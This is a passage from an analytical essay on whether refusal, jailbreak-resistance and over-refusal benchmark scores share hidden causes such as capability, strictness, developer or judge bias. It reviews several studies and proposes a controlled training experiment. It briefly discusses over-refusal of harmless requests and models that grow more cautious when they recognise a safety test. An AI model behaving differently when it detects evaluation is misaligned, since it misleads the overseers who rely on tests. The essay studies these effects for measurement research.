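The pattern of leftover dependence suggests its cause. A single pair of dependent prompts may be near-duplicates, while a block of dependent prompts within one benchmark may share a topic that some developers train against. If many refusal prompts remain dependent on many jailbreak prompts, the likely reasons are a direct link between the two behaviours, a second common cause or a shared judge. An analyst can check whether a shared judge is responsible by rescoring the answers, but the responses alone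 may not distinguish between the other two explanations.

Adding up the dependence between two benchmarks is better than testing each pair of prompts. Two benchmarks of 100 prompts have 10,000 pairs between them, and about 500 would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The analyst also has to treat T as hidden throughout, because adjusting for a noisy estimate of T can leave a correlation that looks like a direct link. If T fully explains the correlation of 0.6 between X and Y in the earlier example, but the estimate of T is 20% noise, X and Y still correlate at about 0.24 after the adjustment. Deaner makes the same point about using school test scores to adjust for aptitude.

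Some dependence between items normally remains after accounting for hidden factors. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 language models on the six general ability benchmarks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six arrangements of hidden factors, from one general factor to a general factor plus correlated factors for each benchmark. All six left pairs of items dependent and underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related. The more flexible arrangements could fit well even after they assigned items to benchmarks at random. So an analyst who finds leftover dependence between two safety benchmarks should compare it with that between other pairs of benchmarks before suspecting a direct link. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that one trait was not enough to explain results on safety benchmarks.

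### Finding direct links among several scores

Other methods look for hidden causes and direct links at the same time. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders Based on Higher-Order Cumulants*, assume linear relationships, non-normal hidden causes and noise, and at least three observed scores for each hidden cause. A fourth-order cumulant is an average of products of four variables, minus what normal variables with the same correlations would produce. If T is all that X and Y share, then

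a/b = cum(X, X, X, Y) / cum(X, X, Y, Y).

This is the fourth-order version of the skewness calculation, and it also works when T is symmetric. Once the loadings are known, the combination cY − bZ cancels T. If T is the only connection between the scores, this combination should be independent of X. If X also affected Y directly, the combination would still contain part of X.

In simulations, the method did well when one hidden cause affected three variables and there were no direct links. When one direct link was added, the method found it in about six of 10 data sets with 500 points, seven of 10 with 1,000 and five of 10 with 2,000. These conditions favored the method, because the noise was a normal variable cubed, which has far heavier tails than most benchmark noise. Model-specific variation that is close to normal on the logit scale would have almost none of the non-normality the method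 relies on.

*Score matching through the roof* allows effects to be curved as well as linear. "Score" here means the slope of the log of the joint density, not a benchmark result. If a variable affects none of the others, its slope depends only on its own residual, which is what remains after predicting it from all the others. The method uses this property to find direct effects. It requires the hidden causes to contribute additively and the noise to be non-normal wherever an effect is linear. The noise must also have positive density everywhere, so percentages would first need a transformation such as the logit.

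### How many models each method needs

The figures for three and four scores in this table come from the worked examples, and the others from published experiments.

| Method | Main assumption about noise | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Two-score test | Additive, and independent of T | No published experiment with a stated size used fewer than 150 |
| Three scores, linear | Uncorrelated between scores | 36 give a standard error of 0.23 for a²; 192 give 0.10 |
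| Four scores, linear | Uncorrelated between scores | About 85 for a difference of 0.12 to reach two standard errors; about 165 to detect it four times in five |
| Three scores, Hu and Schennach | Independent between scores given T | Probably thousands without a formula for each curve |
| Item response model | Responses independent given the trait | 134 to 192, with priors, though many were related |
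| Higher-order cumulants | Non-normal, with linear effects | Unreliable for direct links even with 2,000 |

More prompts can't make up for having too few models in any of these methods, because prompts reduce only the sampling error. More benchmarks can help a little, because an analyst with six scores can calculate the squared loading of refusal from 10 different pairs of other scores and average the results, as Schennach suggests for repeated measurements in general. But the 10 estimates come from the same models, and each extra benchmark needs its own prompts and judge to keep its noise unrelated to that of the others.

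## Is the shared factor general capability?

Even with many benchmarks, an analyst cannot tell from the scores alone what the common cause, T, is. The two-score test recovers the values of T only up to relabelling, and further scores add only information about how strongly each benchmark depends on T. To call T general capability, the analyst has to show that T relates to other measurements as capability would, and that other interpretations of T don't fit as well.

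### Six candidates and what they predict

At least six things could make refusal and attack resistance (the share of attacks that fail) rise together. They differ in what should happen to the over-refusal rate, how they relate to a capability index (a summary of results on many general ability benchmarks), and what should weaken the correlation.

| Common cause | Over-refusal as both safety scores rise | Link with a capability index | What should weaken the correlation |
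|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Falls or stays level | Strong | Comparing models of equal capability |
| Strictness of refusal training | Rises | None needed | Comparing equally strict models |
| Developer | Either way | Either way | Comparing models from one developer |
| Release date | Either way | Positive | Comparing models released around the same time |
| Shared judge | Rises, if the judge is quick to see refusals | None needed | Rescoring one benchmark with another judge |
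| Caution during tests | Rises | Perhaps positive | Using prompts that look like ordinary requests |

A more capable model should be better at recognizing both disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous, whereas a stricter model refuses more requests of every kind. Over-refusal is therefore the most useful third score, although it can't separate strictness from a shared judge or from caution during tests, because both of those also raise it.

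A shared judge creates a correlation only if it treats models differently, for example by counting one model's long safety warnings as refusals on both benchmarks. A model shows caution during tests when it recognizes a safety test and refuses more than it would in ordinary use. If stronger models recognize more tests, this caution will look like an effect of capability.

Developer is a proxy for anything that differs between companies, and release date for anything that changed over time. Either may include capability and strictness. If the correlation disappeared among models from the same developer, that would narrow down the possible shared factors but would not identify which one is responsible.

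### What remains after adjusting for capability

One can test whether the shared factor is general capability by subtracting from each score the part that a capability index predicts, then correlating what remains. If capability is the only connection between the scores, this partial correlation should be zero, but only if the index measures capability perfectly.

Suppose refusal X and attack resistance Y each have a loading of 0.775 on capability T, which gives a correlation of 0.775² = 0.6, and there is no direct link. The index has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that T accounts for 80% of its variance. It therefore correlates with T at √0.8 = 0.894, and with each score at 0.894 × 0.775 = 0.693. The partial correlation is

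(0.6 − 0.693²) / (1 − 0.693²) = 0.12 / 0.52 = 0.23.

The more reliable the index, the smaller the remainder:

| Reliability of the index | Partial correlation with no direct link |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 |

A larger panel of models doesn't help. With about 76 independent models, a partial correlation of 0.23 is two standard errors from zero, so the analyst would report a significant link that doesn't exist.

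If the reliability is known, the analyst can correct for it by dividing the product of the index's two correlations by 0.8. The numerator becomes 0.6 − 0.48/0.8 = 0. But the usual estimates of reliability measure how consistent an index's parts are with one another. Wang and colleagues split their two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, into random halves and estimated reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.97. If an analyst used 0.96 for an index when only 80% of its variance comes from T, the corrected partial correlation would still be 0.20.

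An index can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the dominant factor in capability benchmarks appears to be a proxy for model size. An index that mostly reflects size would score a large older model above a small one trained on better data, even if the two were equally capable.

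The same remainder could also arise if capability is not the common cause. Suppose the index measures capability perfectly, but the true common cause is the amount of safety work on each model, which correlates with capability at 0.894. The partial correlation is again 0.23. The analyst therefore can't tell from a remainder of this size whether capability was measured badly or the common cause is safety work. Neither case involves a direct link between the two scores.

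Measurement error in the capability index can't explain some of the correlations that remain after adjusting for capability. Wang and colleagues found a remaining correlation of 0.72 between safety on harmful agent tasks and resistance to jailbreaks, but their capability index correlated with jailbreak resistance at only 0.08 before any adjustment. If the index has a reliability of 0.8, the capability it measures correlates with jailbreak resistance at about 0.09, so it can't produce a correlation above 0.09 between jailbreak resistance and any other score. However, knowledge tests may miss the abilities that agents need, so a different kind of capability could still contribute.

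### How closely safety scores track capability

Ren and colleagues made the first broad comparison of safety benchmarks with capability in 2024. They standardized the scores of 26 chat models on each of 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then extracted the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. This component accounted for 71% of the variance. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

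| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS: recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench: quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Resistance to three sets of jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy: not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

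Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability and training compute. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

This finding is often cited as evidence that safety scores measure capability, but more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. With 26 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.39 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the three jailbreak correlations does. A benchmark's name was also a poor guide to how closely its scores tracked capability. ANLI, an older test built from questions that had fooled earlier models, also counts as a test of adversarial robustness, yet it correlated with capability at 0.815.

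The main objection is that the positive correlations may reflect the history of AI development more than the benchmarks. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a post by adamk, Ren and colleagues, a reader called shash42 pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and that newer models have probably received more safety work. A developer could also lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by adding models with extra safety training to the panel. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models, and suggested that the method makes most sense among models trained with the same mix of techniques.

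The objection is sound, and it applies to negative correlations too. If developers add a new defence to their strongest models, a negative correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance can turn positive even if capability itself has no effect on resistance. Later data are consistent with such a change. In Wang and colleagues' panel of 21 models from 2024–25, this correlation was +0.08. Adding newer models brought the total to 41 and the correlation to +0.34, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.60. The difference between the two panels could be due to chance, and Ren and colleagues used different attacks, so this is only weak evidence of a trend.

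If we take the figure of 0.34 at face value and again assume a reliability of 0.8, capability has a loading of about 0.38 on jailbreak resistance. Even if capability completely determined refusal, it could produce a correlation of at most 0.38 between refusal and jailbreak resistance. A correlation of 0.6 in a panel would also require another common cause or a direct link between the two.

The case that capability is the shared factor is stronger for other kinds of safety. Across 53 models, Desai and colleagues found that several groups of safety benchmarks, including those on ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. For example, the bias benchmark BBQ includes questions about which person in a story is strong when the story gives no evidence either way. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice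 or poor reasoning. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

Over-refusal showed the opposite pattern. OR-Bench's average absolute correlation with other over-refusal benchmarks was 0.52 to 0.62 higher than with reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' study, a model must identify which stored records of agent behaviour are unsafe. The headline score, F1, correlated with MMLU at 0.76. The share of harmless records that the model correctly labelled safe, calculated from the same answers, correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. An analyst could therefore conclude that R-Judge tracks capability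 or that it doesn't, depending on the metric.

### The case for strictness

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for the shared factors directly. They fitted a separate item response model to each of eight safety benchmarks, which gave every language model eight estimated traits, and then ran a factor analysis on the traits of 134 models. A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance, a two-factor model 69%, and a three-factor model 77%. The one-factor model fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32 on a measure of misfit where values below 0.06 count as a close fit.

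The strongest pattern looks like strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which we would not expect if the shared factor were purely capability. The same pattern appeared when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single factor to all the individual responses.

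The other two factors are harder to interpret. TruthfulQA shares one with Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, and this factor is almost uncorrelated with strictness (0.01). TruthfulQA tracked capability in Ren and colleagues' study, so the low correlation suggests that strictness is distinct from capability. The evidence is weak, because Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had no capability index. The third factor combines AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with Health-ORSC, a medical benchmark, and correlates with strictness at 0.65.

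A shared scoring method remains a serious rival explanation. Language models judge all four benchmarks in the strictness factor, and a search for set phrases scores both benchmarks in the third factor. If the language-model judges tend to label some models' answers as refusals too readily, they will raise those models' scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and lower them on OR-Bench-Hard, as strictness would. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench use different judges, so judge bias is less likely to explain all of the 0.89, but the two judges could share a bias.

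Desai and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They included a multiple-choice version of a refusal benchmark, which needs no judge. It ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests did than like refusal benchmarks with written answers and a language-model judge. The answer format changed along with the judge, so the judge may not explain the difference, but sharing the label "refusal" did little to make the rankings agree.

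They also found a strong inverse relationship between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which supports the strictness explanation with a different set of models. In their response-level analysis, two separate traits predicted answers on refusal and over-refusal benchmarks better than one shared trait did. Unless they reversed the over-refusal scores first, a single strictness trait would also give this result, because their shared-trait model can't represent a trait that raises one score and lowers the other.

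The strictness explanation fits Wang and colleagues' agent benchmarks less well. Safety on harmful agent tasks correlated strongly with jailbreak resistance but was uncorrelated with over-refusal (−0.01 across 17 models). However, only two models in the panel refused more than 15% of the harmless prompts, so over-refusal varied little and any correlation with it would be hard to detect.

### Developers and release dates

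Models with similar capability can differ greatly in safety depending on who made them. Wang and colleagues adjusted the safety rankings for capability and compared seven developers with at least three models each. Differences between developers accounted for a little over half of the remaining variation in rank for jailbreak resistance (effect size 0.57) and about a third for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (0.34). The jailbreak effect size stayed between 0.41 and 0.69 when any one developer was left out. Within single developers, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

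This is hard to explain if capability is the main common cause. It fits a cause that developers control, such as the strictness of their policies or the quality of their safety data. However, the panel has only a few models per developer, and developers also differ in capabilities that knowledge tests don't measure.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks in ten languages on 16 models, most of them at four sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. The safest Claude configuration used Claude 3 Haiku, with a jailbreak rate of 2.3%, and the least safe used the much newer Claude Haiku 4.5, with 4.4% at the same sampling setting. The safest Gemini configuration (3.5%) also used an older model than the least safe one (11.8%), though at a different setting. Among the OpenAI models, the safest configuration used a newer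 model than the least safe one. If capability or release date alone determined jailbreak resistance, the newer model should have been safer in all three comparisons.

Release date also does not explain the broader pattern. Desai and colleagues separately analysed the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after, and their main findings held in both groups. Each group still covers many months, so release date may still have some effect within each group.

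### Why the studies find different numbers of factors

The factor analyses appear to contradict each other on how many dimensions safety has. Zhang and colleagues found one, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two, and Wang and colleagues found none. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study included in its analysis.

| Study | Language models | Scores analysed | Factors found |
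|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 16, in 61 configurations | Harmful prompts from one benchmark, in 10 languages | One |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Eight safety benchmarks, including over-refusal | Two or three |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 | Three agent-safety benchmarks and two knowledge tests | None |

Analysing only harmful prompts can hide a second cause. Suppose strictness S and capability C are unrelated, and every harmful-request benchmark has the form

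0.7S + 0.5C + noise,

with all variances equal to 1. Any two such benchmarks correlate at 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74, and a factor analysis finds a single factor. That factor correlates with strictness at 0.81 and with capability at 0.58, so it is a mixture of the two. Now add a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests, which strictness lowers and capability raises:

−0.7S + 0.5C + noise.

This benchmark correlates with the others at −0.49 + 0.25 = −0.24. A second factor appears when the analysis includes two benchmarks of this kind, although there were already two causes before the second was added.

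Zhang and colleagues analysed only whether models gave safe responses to harmful prompts, using one judge and the same prompts translated into each language. The largest eigenvalue, which measures how much variation one dimension captures, was 7.37 times the second largest, and they required a ratio of at least 3. On a second dataset with different prompts, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline. Their result is good evidence that models that refuse one category of harm tend to refuse the others, but strictness, capability and differences between developers would each produce this pattern.

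The mix of models in the panel may also have made the single dimension look stronger than it is. Sixteen of the 61 configurations were Grok models, with jailbreak rates from 5.3% to 28.1%, while no configuration from another developer exceeded 11.8%, so part of that dimension may reflect the difference between Grok and the other models.

Wang and colleagues tested too few models to detect anything but a very strong factor. With 18 models and five scores, the first component had to explain about 44% of the variance to exceed the usual threshold set from random data. It explained 41% when they used ranks and 49% when they used raw scores. They reported no factor and made no claim about hidden structure, which seems right, but a result this close to the threshold from so few models is poor evidence that no common cause exists. The three safety benchmarks also measure different things, since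 one tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour by others and two test how the model itself behaves.

With 134 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues still couldn't determine the number of factors. Two of their criteria favoured two factors, and two favoured three. The only conclusion they consider robust is that at least two are needed. A single common cause may still be a reasonable approximation for two benchmarks that both reward refusing harmful requests, but probably not for a pair that includes an over-refusal benchmark.

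### What changes when someone intervenes

Correlations across finished models can't show what would happen if a developer changed one thing, but a few experiments have tested this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. On HarmBench, applying this instruction to every prompt raised a model's estimated trait by a median of 1.69 logits. For a prompt with a discrimination of 1, that would raise the chance of a safe response from 50% to 84%. The increase is larger than the trait's standard deviation across models, which is roughly 1, so caution during tests is strong enough to be a common cause.

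It is unclear whether recognizing a test is a hidden common cause in practice. The experiment's prompt both revealed the test and asked for caution, so the result doesn't show that models become more cautious when they recognize a test unprompted. This reaction would also have to be stronger in some models than in others to make the two benchmark scores correlate across models.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the training data instead. They fine-tuned four small base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the responses. In one version, each response to a harmful request began with a stock refusal, such as an apology, followed by an explanation of the danger. In another, they removed the stock refusal and kept the explanation. The table shows the results for two of the models.

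| | Llama-3.1-8B, refusal and explanation | Llama-3.1-8B, explanation only | Mistral-7B, refusal and explanation | Mistral-7B, explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless prompts (XSTest) | 39% | 71% | 49% | 75% |
| Answers harmless prompts (OKTest) | 41% | 60% | 55% | 77% |
| Complies with direct harmful requests (AdvBench) | 2% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Complies with direct harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) | 2% | 6% | 0% | 6% |
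| Complies on jailbreak-style benchmarks (average of four) | 21% | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Average on capability benchmarks | 54.1% | 53.3% | 47.1% | 47.7% |

Removing the stock refusal roughly halved over-refusal on XSTest but hardly changed jailbreak results or capability. So over-refusal and jailbreak resistance can move separately, at least in small models with this kind of training. If a single strictness setting controlled all three rates, such a large fall in over-refusal should have let many more attacks through. The correlation between over-refusal and jailbreak resistance in a panel may reflect how developers usually train their models, and a developer who trains differently could break it.

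The experiment also changed jailbreak resistance without much change in over-refusal. When Kim and Kim kept the stock refusal but removed the explanation, Mistral's average compliance on the jailbreak-style benchmarks rose from 16% to 27%. The model still answered about as many harmless prompts and refused at least 95% of direct harmful requests. The explanations seem to have taught it something that helped it resist attacks but didn't show up on the direct requests because they were too easy.

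Another of their experiments suggests that strictness is partly tied to particular words. They added the stock refusal only to training responses for requests containing one chosen word, such as "shoot". Llama then answered 72% of harmless prompts containing that word, down from 88%. Its compliance hardly changed for three of the other four words but fell from 60% to 42% for "money", so the effect spread somewhat.

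None of this tests whether refusing plain harmful requests directly improves jailbreak resistance. The models refused at least 94% of those requests in every version in the table, so the supposed cause barely varied. The rise in compliance on MaliciousInstruct is a small exception, and jailbreak resistance did not fall with it. The earlier fine-tuning experiment with GPT-3.5 has a different weakness. It trained the model on attacks, so it changed jailbreak resistance, the supposed effect, first.

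### A training comparison that could separate the explanations

To separate a direct link from a common cause, a researcher could start many training runs from the same model checkpoint, so that capability is the same at the outset, and assign the runs to different training data at random:

1. The control runs receive only ordinary instructions.
2. The refusal runs also receive plainly worded harmful requests with refusals, plus enough harmless look-alikes with helpful answers to keep over-refusal at the control level.
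3. The attack runs receive adversarially phrased harmful requests with refusals, and the same harmless look-alikes.
4. The strictness runs receive the plain harmful requests without the look-alikes, so that over-refusal can rise.

All runs should have the same number of training steps. The researcher then measures the three rates on new prompts, with different judges for refusal and attack resistance, and checks that capability hasn't changed. The amount of safety data should leave refusal rates between 40% and 80%, because a score near its ceiling can't show much change.

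| Explanation | Refusal runs | Attack runs | Strictness runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal affects attack resistance | Both scores rise | Only attack resistance rises | Both scores rise |
| Attack resistance affects refusal | Only refusal rises | Both scores rise | Only refusal rises |
| Strictness is the common cause | Only refusal rises | Only attack resistance rises | Both scores rise, with over-refusal |
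| Capability is the common cause | Only refusal rises | Only attack resistance rises | Only refusal rises |

Even if both scores rise in the refusal runs, the training data may have improved attack resistance in some way that doesn't pass through refusal, as the explanations apparently did in Kim and Kim's experiment. Raising refusal with a second recipe that uses different topics and a different style of response would help to check this. If the link is direct, attack resistance should depend on how far refusal rises and not on the recipe. If one recipe raises refusal by 1 logit and attack resistance by 0.5, another that raises refusal by 0.6 should raise attack resistance by about 0.3.

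The number of runs matters more than the number of prompts, because two runs on the same data can get different scores. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, detecting an effect of 0.3 logits 80% of the time takes about 16 runs per group.

Testing the effect of capability requires several checkpoints of different strength, none with earlier safety training, that are all given the same safety data. If the stronger checkpoints then do better on both scores, the extra safety work that newer models usually receive can't be the reason. This would answer the main objection to Ren and colleagues' correlations. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers can control for capability by holding the model constant, but that later work has often dropped such rules. When a developer reports its own before-and-after comparison, it is therefore worth checking that the underlying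 model was the same.

The results would also show how much of the correlation in a panel the direct link leaves unexplained. Suppose that in the experiment, raising refusal by one standard deviation of the panel raises attack resistance by 0.2 standard deviations. If the two scores correlate at 0.6 across the panel, and the effect is about the same size in other models, the direct link accounts for 0.2 of that correlation. The remaining 0.4 has to come from common causes, shared scoring or the selection of models.
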